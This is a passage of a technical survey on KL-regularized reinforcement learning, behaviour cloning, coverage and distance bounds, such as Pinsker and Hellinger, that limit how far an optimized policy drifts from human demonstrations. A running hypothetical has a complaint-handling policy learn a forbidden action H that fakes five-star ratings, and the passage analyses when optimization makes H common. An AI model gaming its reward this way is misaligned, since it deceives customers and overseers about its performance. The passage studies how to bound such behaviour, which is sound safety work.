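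If the reward is simply success or failure, the policy closest to β that always succeeds is β conditioned on success. Suppose ordinary, staff-like replies get five stars 30 percent of the time. Conditioning on five stars then gives a policy with a KL divergence of 1.2 nats from β, and raises the probability of H from one in a million to about 3.3 in a million. If honest replies got five stars only once in a million complaints, H would make up half of all successes, so the closest policy would choose it half the time. If only H got the reward, as in Cohen and colleagues' assumption that nothing but unsafe behavior achieves near-maximal reward, the closest successful policy would choose H every time, and its KL divergence from β would be 13.8 nats.

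## Demonstration-regularized reinforcement learning and the guarantee on performance

Imitating people and then optimizing near the imitator does work if the only goal is to earn at least about as much reward as the people did. The guarantee requires only a small KL(τ‖β), the divergence that log loss reduces, so it doesn't need a triangle inequality.

### The humans as a rival candidate

Write J(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π over an episode, and suppose the optimizer finds the policy that maximizes

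J(π) − λ · KL(π‖β),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The humans' policy τ is one of the candidates, so the winner must score at least as well as τ on this objective:

J(π) − λ · KL(π‖β) ≥ J(τ) − λ · KL(τ‖β)

KL(π‖β) is never negative, so dropping it from the left side leaves a valid inequality:

J(π) ≥ J(τ) − λ · KL(τ‖β)

The proof compares π and τ through KL(π‖β) and KL(τ‖β), so it doesn't need the distance from π to τ. If the optimizer falls short of the maximum by ε, the guaranteed reward also falls by ε. The result is even simpler with a hard KL budget. If the budget is at least KL(τ‖β), then τ is within it, so the best policy within the budget earns at least J(τ).

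The guarantee for the optimized policy is stronger than the one for the imitator. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and KL(τ‖β) = 0.02 nats, then by Pinsker's inequality the imitator earns at most 0.1 less than the humans. After optimization with λ = 0.1, the policy earns at most 0.002 less than the humans.

The penalized problem also has an exact solution. For a single choice with reward R(a), *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it by setting the derivative of the objective to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1:

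π(a) = β(a) · exp( R(a)/λ ) / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for R(a) and averaging under τ shows that the humans' penalized score is below the maximum by exactly λ · KL(τ‖π). Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, gives the corresponding identity for decisions that unfold over many steps. The inequality above therefore becomes an equation:

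J(π) = J(τ) − λ · KL(τ‖β) + λ · KL(π‖β) + λ · KL(τ‖π)

The guarantee omits the last two terms, which both measure how far π has moved. So the optimized policy can exceed the guaranteed reward by a wide margin only by moving far from the imitator or the humans.

Suppose staff-like replies in the shop earn an average reward of 0.3, while H earns 1. With λ = 0.1, the exact solution takes H about once in 900 conversations. With λ = 0.05, it takes H in 55 percent of them and earns an average of 0.68. The guarantee holds easily, because its lower bound is less than a ten-millionth below 0.3. But the share of conversations that end in a genuine five-star rating falls from 30 percent to 14 percent.

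A strong penalty would prevent this. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the exact solution never makes an action more than e^(1/λ) times as likely as it was under β. This limit is 2.7 at λ = 1, but at λ = 0.05 it is 485 million, which is too loose to restrict the probability of H.

### From demonstrations to reward

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* formalizes this comparison as a theorem about how much data the method needs. The setting is a finite decision process with S states, A actions in each state and episodes of L steps. An expert supplies N complete episodes without rewards. The learner first clones the expert, then interacts with the environment, observes rewards and optimizes its policy with a KL penalty for diverging from the clone.

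The clone applies Laplace's rule to the expert's actions in each state at every step. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result satisfies

KL(τ‖β) ≤ [ 6SAL · log(2e⁴N) · log(12LN²/δ) + 18AL ] / N

as long as N is at least A. The divergence covers the whole episode. Apart from the logarithms it shrinks as 1/N, and the paper proves a lower bound of the same order, so no cloning method can do much better in general.

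Sampling error usually shrinks only as 1/√N, but log loss allows a faster rate. The clone fits the demonstrations at least about as well as a slightly smoothed version of the expert does, so its true divergence, KL(τ‖β), is at most the sampling error. That error is proportional to the square root of KL(τ‖β)/N, up to smaller terms. Solving the resulting quadratic inequality gives a divergence of order 1/N.

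The constants in the bound are large. For the shop, with one state, two actions, one step, a million records and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.0074 nats, while the actual divergence is about 10⁻⁶. For a process with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, the bound is about 800 nats with a million demonstrations, which is useless, and 1.5 nats with a billion. The formula is more useful for seeing how the error scales than for estimating the error of a particular system.

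The theorem also requires the clone to give every action some minimum probability. If the clone gave zero probability to even one action the human takes, the guarantee on reward could be vacuous. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) shows that this failure is real. It constructs decision problems in which a clone that copies observed frequencies has at least an even chance of missing an essential action, unless there are at least 1/(20ε) demonstrations. When the clone misses that action, no policy restricted to the clone's actions comes within ε of the demonstrator's reward.

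Their remedy is to model the range of human behavior consistent with the data, which spreads probability more widely where demonstrations are scarce. This makes later optimization more effective but also gives more probability to actions the humans would never take. Under Laplace's rule, for example, after a single demonstration in a state with ten actions, the nine unobserved actions together get 9/11 of the probability.

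#### Why more demonstrations mean fewer trials

Suppose the expert earns within ε_E of the best possible reward, and the optimizer comes within ε_RL of the best penalized reward. Theorem 2 of *Demonstration-Regularized RL* then follows from the comparison with τ:

best possible reward − J(π) ≤ ε_E + ε_RL + λ · KL(τ‖β)

A large λ makes the last term larger but the optimization easier. The paper's algorithm for finite processes explores actions whose value is still uncertain, and it needs on the order of L⁵S²A/(λε) episodes to get within ε of the best penalized reward, ignoring logarithms. The learner should therefore choose the largest λ it can afford. Since KL(τ‖β) is of order SAL/N, that is about Nε/(SAL), and substituting it gives

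L⁶S³A²/(Nε²) episodes.

The number of episodes the learner needs is proportional to 1/(ε²N), where N is the number of demonstrations, so doubling the demonstrations halves the episodes needed. Without demonstrations, the number of episodes is proportional to 1/ε².

The result assumes that the expert is nearly optimal for the reward in use. Then no forbidden action can earn much more than the expert does, and a large λ reduces the reward only slightly. The shop violates this assumption, because the staff earn 0.3 and H earns 1. The theorem still holds with ε_E = 0.7, but it guarantees a reward of only about 0.3, which the staff already earn.

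*Demonstration-Regularized RL* extends the method to rewards learned from human preferences. The clone generates pairs of episodes, people choose the better of each pair, and the learner fits a reward model to their choices. The learner then optimizes the estimated reward with a penalty for diverging from the clone. With enough demonstrations and comparisons, the policy comes within ε of the best true reward after a number of episodes of the same order as before. The penalty helps because the reward model is most accurate near the clone's behavior, which produced the episodes people compared.

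This version can limit how often the policy uses H if the true reward penalizes H, but the limit is weak. If each use of H earns c less reward than the best policy, a policy within ε of the best can use H at most ε/c of the time. With ε = 0.01 and c = 1, this bound allows H in one conversation in a hundred, which is ten thousand times the imitator's rate.

#### Later results on the same problem

Liu determines how many samples the penalized problem requires when the learner can test any action in any state without first having to reach that state, which makes the problem somewhat easier. For moderately small errors, the number grows as the cube of the effective episode length, and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) handles processes with too many states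 to list by assuming that the function giving each action's value belongs to a known class.

*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the learner observes rewards. Its algorithm learns a reward that separates the expert's behavior from its own, and penalizes both the policy and the reward. The numbers of demonstrations and trial episodes it needs each grow only as 1/ε, even if the expert acts randomly. However, ε here measures the gap in the penalized objective, so the result does not replace the guarantee on ordinary reward.

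### When training does not reach the maximum

All of these guarantees depend on getting close to the best penalized reward, which the training methods for language models may fail to do. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies REINFORCE, the basic method behind PPO and GRPO. REINFORCE raises the probability of responses in proportion to their reward. In one problem the paper constructs, the base model finds an optimal response within six tries on average, but during training the probability of that response falls almost to zero while the average reward rises. Getting within ε of the best reward then takes a number of steps that grows exponentially in 1/√ε.

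The construction uses exact gradients and a separate parameter for each response, so neither noise nor a poor network explains the failure. A KL penalty toward the base model doesn't prevent it. The penalty must be weak to allow nearly optimal reward, and a weak penalty pulls the policy back only after the optimal response has become extremely rare. The weaker guarantee that π earns at least J(β) still holds if training starts at β and never lowers the penalized reward.

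As a remedy, Huang and colleagues propose repeatedly resetting the reference to the latest policy. Each stage can then use a strong penalty, which makes the stage easier to solve, and the stages together can still reach the best reward. The guarantee on performance also holds, because the previous policy is a candidate with zero penalty at each stage, so an exact solution never has a lower reward than that policy.

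The limit on distance from β no longer holds over repeated stages. For a single choice, ten exactly solved stages with λ = 0.5 give the same policy as one stage with λ = 0.05. In the shop, the first stage raises H to only about four in a million, but H reaches 55 percent by the end of the tenth.

### Coverage

KL(τ‖β) can be large because of a few human actions that the imitator nearly misses, even if the imitator is good enough for further training. Chen and colleagues therefore use a more detailed measure, the *coverage profile*:

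Cov_N(τ‖β) = probability under τ that τ(a)/β(a) ≥ N

It is the share of human behavior that is at least N times less likely under the imitator than under the human, so smaller values are better. For language models, a is a complete response to a prompt, and the probability is also averaged over prompts.

The bound KL(τ‖β)/log(N/e) on what β can underrate is a bound on this profile. To derive it, let r = τ(a)/β(a), so that KL(τ‖β) is the average of log r under τ. The average of 1/r under τ is the total probability that β gives to actions the humans take, which is at most 1. Hence

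KL(τ‖β) ≥ average under τ of ( log r − 1 + 1/r )

The expression in parentheses is never negative, and it increases once r exceeds 1. Whenever r is at least N, it is at least log N − 1, or log(N/e). Actions with such ratios have total probability Cov_N(τ‖β), so they alone contribute at least Cov_N(τ‖β) · log(N/e) to the average. For N above e, dividing gives

Cov_N(τ‖β) ≤ KL(τ‖β) / log(N/e)

Chen and colleagues show that this bound is nearly the best possible. For example, suppose people take some action one time in ten and the imitator takes it one time in a thousand. Coverage at N = 100 is then 0.1, the divergence is 0.367 nats, and the formula gives a bound of 0.102.

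Good coverage, however, does not imply a small KL divergence. When a frequency-copying model misses a rare human action, KL(τ‖β) is infinite, but coverage worsens only by the probability of that action. Chen and colleagues prove that log-loss training can achieve good coverage with much less data than a small KL divergence requires, partly because the divergence can grow with the length of the text.

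#### How coverage chains

Coverage matters for *best-of-N sampling*, which draws N responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. If a good response is N times rarer under the model than under the policy developers want to match, finding it takes on the order of N draws. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is enough for best-of-N to come close to that policy's reward, and that with poor coverage it fails for at least one reward function.

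The policy that developers want to match is usually better than the average human in the data. Suppose 10 percent of the human responses to each prompt solve the task, and let T be the human policy restricted to those responses. T makes each successful response exactly ten times as likely as τ does. If β underrates a response by a factor of N relative to T, it must underrate it by at least N/10 relative to τ. Such responses are also at most ten times as common under T as under τ. Therefore

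Cov_N(T‖β) ≤ 10 · Cov_{N/10}(τ‖β)

An error of ε at N/10 becomes at most 10ε at N. For example, if the imitator underrates 0.1 percent of human responses by a factor of 10 or more, it underrates at most 1 percent of successful ones by a factor of 100 or more. Chen and colleagues' bound then implies that best-of-N with 922 draws comes within 2 percentage points of T's success rate.

For policies without a fixed maximum ratio, their general rule adds the share of T's behavior that exceeds the chosen ratio:

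Cov_{MN}(T‖β) ≤ M · Cov_N(τ‖β) + Cov_M(T‖τ)

This chain from task to data to model works because the ratios multiply and the factor M accounts for the change from averaging under τ to averaging under T. The chain of KL divergences has no such factor.

#### Experiments with paths through graphs

Chen and colleagues tested the idea by training small transformers to find paths through layered graphs. Each graph had four valid paths, and the training data always used one of them. One rule determined that path in 90 percent of the graphs, and the opposite rule determined it in the other 10 percent. The prompt contained enough information to tell the two kinds of graph apart, but that information was too hard for the model to extract.

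During training, KL(τ‖β) fell steadily. Coverage improved at first and then got worse, as the model lost the less common rule in fitting the more common one. Coverage and KL predicted best-of-N success about equally well for small N, but coverage predicted it better for large N. The checkpoint with the lowest KL was not the best one for repeated sampling.

A simplified version with two paths shows why. Suppose the model cannot tell which rule applies.

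| Model's choice | KL(τ‖β), nats | Cov₈(τ‖β) | Success with 1 draw | Success with 8 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each rule half the time | 0.69 | 0 | 50% | 99.6% |
| Common rule 90% of the time | 0.33 | 0.1 | 82% | 95.7% |

The second model has less than half the divergence and does better with one draw, but it does worse with eight.

Another experiment varied path length and included some graphs whose rule the model could not learn. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to path length, while coverage stayed the same. The unlearnable graphs added to the divergence at every step, but they made up the same small share of the data at any length.

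*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in OLMo-3 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Its method skips the training examples on which the model has already improved most. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised the share of problems solved within 16 attempts by up to 16.8 percentage points in coding and 3.1 in mathematics, though one mathematics benchmark showed no gain. After reinforcement learning, single-attempt accuracy was up to 3.9 points higher. These are the largest gains, but they support the claim that the imitator with the lowest log loss need not be the best one to optimize.

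Optimization can also reduce coverage in large models. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) compared models before and after post-training on tasks such as calling software tools. The smallest models, with 3 to 4 billion parameters, gained more solvable tasks than they lost, mainly because they learned basic skills such as writing valid tool calls. The largest models lost more than they gained, and their base versions solved more tasks when given enough attempts. This loss can occur even when the average reward rises, and the guarantee on performance covers only the average.

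#### Actions outside the coverage profile

Coverage chains from what people do to what the model can do, which is the direction performance requires. Like KL(τ‖β), it is almost insensitive to H. Suppose the imitator took H in 40 percent of conversations and otherwise behaved exactly like the staff. It would give every staff reply 60 percent of its true probability, which is an underestimate by a factor of less than 2, so Cov₂(τ‖β) would be zero. Best-of-N sampling could easily find the staff's best replies, but if H had a higher reward, it would select H whenever H appeared among the draws.

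## Cloned baseline policies and bounds through total variation and Hellinger distance

A guarantee on average reward doesn't limit how often the optimized policy does things that people avoid. One can bound that frequency by converting each KL divergence into a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, usually total variation or Hellinger distance, and adding the distances. Both conversions are valid, but they lose a good deal of information about rare events, and the resulting bounds guarantee almost nothing at the KL budgets that language model developers have used.

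### Pinsker's inequality and the total variation chain

The triangle inequality for total variation takes one line. For any event A,

π(A) − τ(A) = [π(A) − β(A)] + [β(A) − τ(A)] ≤ TV(π,β) + TV(β,τ)

The left side equals TV(π,τ) for the event that maximizes it. *E_γ-Resolvability* (Liu, Cuff and Verdú, 2015) proves a more general version in the same way for the hockey-stick divergence E_γ(P‖Q), which is the largest value of P(A) − γQ(A) over all events A and equals total variation when γ = 1.

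Pinsker's inequality converts KL into total variation:

TV(P,Q) ≤ √( KL(P‖Q)/2 )

The proof in Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, also shows where the inequality is weak. Suppose there are only two outcomes, and one of them has probability p under P and q under Q. The KL divergence is then an integral:

KL(P‖Q) = ∫ from q to p of (p − x) / ( x(1 − x) ) dx

Since x(1 − x) is at most 1/4, replacing 1/(x(1 − x)) with 4 gives a lower bound of 2(p − q)² on the integral. With more than two outcomes, the same argument applies to the event whose probabilities under P and Q differ most, because the data-processing inequality implies that the two-outcome divergence is at most the full divergence.

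Applying Pinsker's inequality to each link gives the chain:

TV(π,τ) ≤ √( KL(π‖β)/2 ) + √( KL(τ‖β)/2 )

Total variation is symmetric, so a small KL(τ‖β) from imitation is enough to bound TV(β,τ), even though the arguments are reversed. In the example that Cohen and colleagues use to prove Proposition 1, with ε = 0.01, KL(π‖τ) is infinite, but the chain bounds TV(π,τ) by 0.05. The true distance is 0.005, which is the probability that π commits the forbidden act.

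A bound on total variation doesn't imply a bound on KL(π‖τ). *Minimum KL-divergence on complements of L₁ balls* (2012) notes that for every positive total variation distance, there are two distributions that far apart whose KL divergence is infinite. This may not matter much for safety, because total variation directly limits how much more often any harmful event can happen.

The weakness comes from replacing 1/(x(1 − x)) with 4. The two are equal at x = 1/2, but at x = 10⁻⁶ the first is about a million. Pinsker's inequality therefore gives the same minimum divergence for raising the probability of H as for raising that of an event with probability 1/2 by the same amount. The table compares the resulting limits on π(H) with the largest value the optimizer can reach when β(H) is one in a million. It also includes the Bretagnolle–Huber bound, an alternative to Pinsker for large divergences.

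| KL(π‖β), nats | Largest possible π(H) | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.054 | 0.077 |
| 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 1.06 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| 6.2 | 0.5 | no limit | 0.9990 |
| 13.8 | 1 | no limit | 0.9999995 |

The imitation link adds only 0.0007 to these figures, but this term is also loose, at about 700 times the true distance between β and τ. Li and colleagues describe the same pattern in language models, where Pinsker's inequality is loose when the divergence is concentrated on a few tokens.

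For long texts, the bound also depends on when KL divergence is converted to total variation. Li and colleagues consider 4,096 tokens with a KL divergence of at most 10⁻⁴ nats each. Converting each token separately bounds its total variation at 0.007, and these bounds add up to 29, which is useless because total variation can't exceed 1. Adding the KL divergences first gives 0.41 nats, which converts to a bound of 0.45. Better accounting of this kind lowers their bound on the error of a policy update from 1,677 to 8.2, assuming that the whole text diverges by only 0.01 nats. Measuring total variation directly can lower it further, to 4.1 in their example. Even that bound is weak, because the maximum reward is 1.

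### Budgets above two nats

At 2 nats Pinsker's bound reaches 1, and from there on it permits everything. Canonne remarks that it can't even show that two distributions with a KL divergence below 2.01 nats have a total variation distance bounded away from 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound stays below 1 for every finite divergence:

TV(P,Q) ≤ √( 1 − e^(−KL(P‖Q)) )

To prove that 1 − TV² is at least e^(−KL(P‖Q)), we sum the smaller of P(x) and Q(x) over all outcomes, which gives 1 − TV, and then the larger, which gives 1 + TV. The product of these sums is 1 − TV². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this product is at least the square of Σ √(P(x)Q(x)), which by Jensen's inequality is at least e^(−KL(P‖Q)).

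The Bretagnolle–Huber bound is looser than Pinsker's by a factor of up to √2 at small divergences and becomes tighter above about 1.59 nats. *Retroactive Advantage Correction* (2026), which deals with delayed feedback in reinforcement learning from human preferences, takes the smaller of Pinsker's bound and 1 − e^(−KL)/2, which is slightly weaker than Bretagnolle–Huber. In its simulations, the combined bound always held but was about ten times too large at small divergences.

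At 10 nats, the smaller of the budgets in the Mixtral experiment, the Bretagnolle–Huber bound is 0.99998. At 20 nats it is below 1 by only about one part in a billion. No other inequality could improve much on this, because conditioning β on an event of probability e^(−10) gives a policy exactly 10 nats from β, with a total variation distance of 0.99995. A developer who wants a useful bound on harm from the chain therefore needs a budget well below one nat for the whole episode, or has to use more information than the two divergences.

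### Safe policy improvement with a cloned baseline

Some methods for *batch reinforcement learning* chain the imitation and optimization stages through their effect on reward and use a total variation argument only for the imitation stage. In this setting, the learner has records of past decisions and their results but can't try anything new before deployment. Ordinary methods often do badly here because the learner may choose an action whose value it has estimated from two or three records with lucky results.

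Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) proposed a remedy known as SPIBB in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*. The learner counts how often each action appears in each state in the data. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy must give that action the same probability as the old policy, called the *baseline*. The learner may redistribute the remaining probability among the other actions. With high probability, the new policy earns at least as much as the baseline, minus an error ζ that shrinks as the threshold rises.

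SPIBB needs the baseline's probabilities, which developers don't have if the decisions came from doctors, farmers or complaint staff. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) replaces the baseline with a clone. The clone copies the observed action frequencies in each recorded state and chooses uniformly in states with no records. Here the true baseline is τ, the clone is β, and the improved policy is π.

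#### The two links

J is again the expected total reward, but with later rewards discounted, so that L = 1/(1 − discount factor) serves as an effective episode length. The proof splits the difference that matters into two:

J(π) − J(τ) = [ J(π) − J(β) ] + [ J(β) − J(τ) ]

SPIBB's own guarantee, applied with the clone as the baseline, keeps the first bracket above −ζ. The second bracket is the error of imitation. To bound it, let d_τ(x,a) be the expected discounted number of times that τ takes action a in state x, and define d_β likewise. A policy's value is the sum of these visits multiplied by the rewards. If every reward lies between −r and r, then

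| J(β) − J(τ) | ≤ r · Σ | d_β(x,a) − d_τ(x,a) |

The sum on the right is the L1 distance between the two sets of visits. It is a true metric, equal to twice the total variation distance once the visits are rescaled to add up to 1, so it can pass through a third point. Simão and colleagues choose the visits recorded in the archive, d_D:

‖d_β − d_τ‖ ≤ ‖d_τ − d_D‖ + ‖d_β − d_D‖

Their Lemma 3.1 bounds the distance between τ's true visits and those in the archive. Take any set of state–action pairs, and ask what share of the discounted time the N recorded episodes spend in it. Changing one episode changes the average share by at most 1/N, so a standard concentration inequality limits how far the average can stray from its expected value. With S states and k actions there are 2^(Sk) such sets, of which the empty set and the full set can't deviate. Adding up the failure probabilities of the rest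 gives

probability that ‖d_τ − d_D‖/L ≥ ε is at most (2^(Sk) − 2) · e^(−Nε²/2)

The paper argues that the same bound applies to the clone's distance from the archive, because the clone comes from that archive and so should lie closer to it than to a fresh one. This is plausible, but the proof contains no separate derivation of it.

#### Theorem 3.2 and what it costs

Putting the pieces together, Theorem 3.2 states that with probability at least 1 − δ − 2δ′,

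J(π) ≥ J(τ) − ζ − 2rL · √( ( 3Sk + 4 log(1/δ′) ) / (2N) )

where δ is the failure probability of SPIBB with a known baseline and δ′ governs the uncertainty about the clone. The last term is the price of not knowing τ. A developer can reduce ζ by raising the count threshold, but no setting of the algorithm reduces the last term. Simão and colleagues point out that this has to be so. Otherwise one could take an empty archive, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and obtain a guarantee of matching that policy.

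The term depends on the number of episodes rather than the number of recorded actions, because decisions within an episode influence each other. It also grows with the square root of the number of available actions, while the error of ordinary SPIBB depends on that number only logarithmically. For a problem with 50 states and 4 actions, and δ′ = 0.05, the extra term with 2,000 episodes is 78 percent of rL, the largest value any policy could have. Reducing it to 10 percent takes about 122,000 episodes. The original error ζ can be larger still. At the threshold of 7 records used in experiments of this size, its main term is at least 14 times the largest possible value. The theorem therefore shows how the error depends on the data, but the case for using the method in practice rests on the experiments.

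#### Experiments

The first set of experiments used randomly generated problems with 50 states and 4 actions, archives of 10 to 2,000 episodes, and 250,000 repetitions. The baseline was close to optimal, so it was hard to improve. With small archives, the clone did slightly worse than the true baseline on average and much worse in the worst 1 percent of runs, but its average caught up quickly as the archive grew. Oddly, the improved policies did a little better on average with the clone than with the true baseline. The paper's explanation is that the learner benefits where the clone overrates a good action, and can often avoid states where the clone overrates a bad one.

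The second set used a simulated helicopter with nine possible thrusts, a reward of up to 10 for reaching a corner of the map and a reward of −1 for flying too fast. The state is continuous, so the frequency clone doesn't exist. Two other clones took its place, a neural network trained with log loss and a clone that counts actions in nearby states. The tests also included Soft-SPIBB, which lets the learner depart from the baseline everywhere but limits departures more tightly for rarely recorded actions. The table shows results over 1,000 archives of each size.

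| Policy | Average reward, 3,000 records | Better than baseline | Average reward, 10,000 records | Better than baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True baseline | 2.27 | | 2.27 | |
| Neural clone | 1.47 | 0.2% | 1.88 | 3.2% |
| Counting clone | 1.22 | 0% | 1.26 | 0% |
| Soft-SPIBB, true baseline | 2.99 | 99.0% | 3.54 | 100% |
| Soft-SPIBB, neural clone | 2.48 | 76.0% | 3.30 | 99.6% |
| Soft-SPIBB, counting clone | 2.66 | 78.5% | 3.45 | 98.0% |
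| Double-DQN, no baseline | −0.77 | 0.1% | 0.25 | 7.6% |

Both bracketed terms in the proof can be read from the table. With 10,000 records, the counting clone earns 1.01 less than the true baseline, and Soft-SPIBB then gains 2.19 over the clone, for a net improvement of 1.18. Imitation error matters less here than the theorem might suggest, because optimization corrects much of it. With 3,000 records, however, almost a quarter of the policies that started from the neural clone were worse than the baseline, and the worst 1 percent earned 1.71 or less.

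#### What happens to H

Theorem 3.2 concerns total reward, so it would permit a harmful action that earns high reward. SPIBB avoids H because of its count threshold. In the shop, H never appears in the archive, so a frequency clone gives it probability zero, and its count falls below any threshold. The improved policy must therefore give H probability zero too, however much reward H would earn. If the developers used Laplace's rule instead, the policy would have to keep H's probability at one in a million. Neither a KL budget nor a limit on total variation holds an individual action to its baseline probability in this way.

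The protection doesn't extend to states missing from the archive. In those states the clone is uniform, so with 100 possible replies it gives H a probability of 1 percent, and the improved policy must copy that too. The rule also applies state by state, so the optimizer can still favor policies that reach such states more often than the staff would. Laroche and colleagues tested a looser rule under which the learner may lower the probability of a rarely recorded action but not raise it. This version loses the formal guarantee on reward, but in most of their experiments it was both safer and better.

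### What log loss guarantees from a finite sample

The frequency clone works only when there are few states. For large models the natural result to put into the chain is the Hellinger bound from *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. Let Π be a finite set of candidate policies that includes τ, and write |Π| for the number of candidates. Let β be the candidate with the lowest log loss on n independent demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ,

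D_H²(β,τ) ≤ 2 · log(|Π|/δ) / n

If the demonstrations are whole episodes, the distance also covers whole episodes, and the formula doesn't include the episode's length.

No such bound holds for KL(τ‖β), because the candidate with the lowest log loss may give zero probability to a rare human action, just as a frequency-copying model can. Suppose the staff give a full refund and a handwritten apology once in ten million complaints, and the only false candidate never does this but is otherwise the same. An archive of a million complaints has about a 90 percent chance of containing no such response. In that case, the false candidate has the lower log loss, because it gives slightly more probability to everything in the archive. KL(τ‖β) is then infinite, while D_H²(β,τ) is about 10⁻⁷, below the bound of 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ for δ = 0.05.

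The proof shows why Hellinger distance copes with this. For a candidate ν, consider the square root of the ratio ν(a)/τ(a). Its average under τ is

Σ √( τ(a) · ν(a) ) = 1 − D_H²(ν,τ)/2 ≤ e^(−D_H²(ν,τ)/2)

Since the demonstrations are independent, the product of these square roots over all n of them has an average of at most e^(−n·D_H²(ν,τ)/2). By Markov's inequality, the product exceeds |Π|/δ times this bound with probability at most δ/|Π|, so with probability at least 1 − δ no candidate's product does. But β fits the demonstrations at least as well as τ does, so its product is at least 1. Therefore 1 ≤ (|Π|/δ) · e^(−n·D_H²(β,τ)/2), and taking logarithms gives the result. If ν gives an action probability zero, the square root is zero and the average stays finite, whereas log(τ/ν) would be infinite.

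The formula gives a much weaker guarantee for a large network. A model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 112 billion possible settings. If each setting counts as a candidate, the bound drops below 2, the largest possible value of D_H², only after about 78 billion demonstrations. The simple formula is therefore not a suitable way to certify a Hellinger distance for a real language model. The paper also proves versions for infinite families of policies and for cases where τ isn't among the candidates, and these depend on subtler measures of a model's flexibility.

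### The Hellinger chain

Hellinger distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of numbers, √P(x) and √Q(x), so it obeys the triangle inequality. It also gives a convenient bound for single events. For any event A, the square root of P(A) is the length of the part of the first list that belongs to A. The lengths of two lists can't differ by more than the distance between them, so

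√P(A) ≤ √Q(A) + D_H(P,Q)

Going from π to β and then from β to τ gives

√π(A) ≤ √τ(A) + D_H(π,β) + D_H(β,τ)

KL divergence bounds each distance from above. The Jensen step in the Bretagnolle–Huber proof shows that Σ √(P(x)Q(x)) is at least e^(−KL(P‖Q)/2), so D_H²(P,Q) is at most 2(1 − e^(−KL(P‖Q)/2)), which never exceeds KL(P‖Q). Hellinger distance is symmetric, so KL(τ‖β) is enough here too.

Suppose both KL divergences are 0.01 and humans never do A. Each Hellinger distance is then at most 0.1, so √π(A) is at most 0.2 and π(A) is at most 0.04. Chaining Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of 0.14. The exact maximum is 0.027, found by maximizing β(A) subject to τ(A) = 0 and KL(τ‖β) = 0.01, then maximizing π(A) subject to KL(π‖β) = 0.01. The Hellinger bound is therefore only moderately loose here.

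The advantage is specific to rare events. With the same two divergences, the chains compare as follows.

| τ(A) | Hellinger limit on π(A) | Pinsker limit on π(A) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

Pinsker's inequality gives the smaller bound when people do A more than about 6 percent of the time. Both bounds are valid, so a developer can use whichever is smaller.

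With the sample bound, the Hellinger chain extends from raw demonstrations to the optimized policy. For 1,000 candidate policies, a million demonstrations and δ = 0.05, D_H(β,τ) is at most 0.0045, and with a KL budget of 0.01 nats, π(A) is at most 1.1 percent. This bound holds simultaneously for every event A that the humans never bring about, including harmful ones nobody has thought of. A chain that needed a finite KL(τ‖β) could fail because of a single apology missing from the demonstrations. The result assumes that τ is a candidate and that new complaints resemble the old ones, so it doesn't cover the first complaint about a new product.

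Better imitation hardly improves the bound beyond this point. If β were a perfect copy of τ, the formula would still allow π(A) to reach about 0.01, although its true value would be zero. In the running example, with KL(π‖β) = 0.08 and KL(τ‖β) = 10⁻⁶, the formula limits π(H) to 8 percent, but the optimizer can reach only 1 percent. The bound is loose because it adds the distances. The two-outcome inequality uses β(H), so it accounts for how rare H was. A cap on the ratio π/β would go further, because it would multiply β(H) instead of adding to it. When KL(π‖β) exceeds 2 ln 2 (about 1.39 nats), the Hellinger chain permits every value of π(H), even with perfect imitation.

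#### The special case of a deterministic expert

If people always respond to a given situation in the same way, any departure from that behavior is an event A with τ(A) = 0, so the event inequality gives β(A) ≤ D_H²(β,τ). *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* uses this kind of argument to prove that the imitator's expected reward falls short of a deterministic expert's by at most 4R · D_H²(β,τ), where R is the largest possible total reward. The loss therefore shrinks as 1/n, whereas a bound through total variation would give only 1/√n.

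The paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game agreed with the prediction that this loss need not grow with the length of the episode, once the total reward is normalized. Human experts' choices usually vary, and for such experts the leading term of the bound becomes √(6σ² · D_H²(β,τ)), where σ² measures how much the value of the expert's choices fluctuates. The paper proves that the slower rate from this square root is unavoidable in general when the expert's choices vary.

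### Limiting the optimizer by total variation

Total variation is a sensible way to measure the distance from π to τ after a KL budget has constrained π, but it is a bad constraint to give the optimizer, as Cohen and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2. If π has the highest expected utility among all policies within a fixed total variation distance of β, then any action to which π gives a higher probability than β does is optimal for the utility function.

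The proof uses an exchange argument. Suppose π gives a suboptimal action more probability than β does. Moving a tiny amount of probability from that action to an optimal one brings π closer to β on the first action and takes it further away by at most the same amount on the second, so π still satisfies the limit. But its expected reward is now higher, which contradicts the assumption that π was already the best policy within the limit.

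The theorem holds for any β, including a perfect copy of the humans. Suppose β = τ in the shop, so that β(H) = 0, and the developers allow a total variation distance of 0.1. H gets the full reward every time and the staff's replies don't, so the best policy moves a tenth of all probability from the lowest-reward replies to H, the one action the developers fear. One customer in ten then finds a rating form filled in. The chain correctly limits π(H) to 0.1, but the optimizer reaches that limit.

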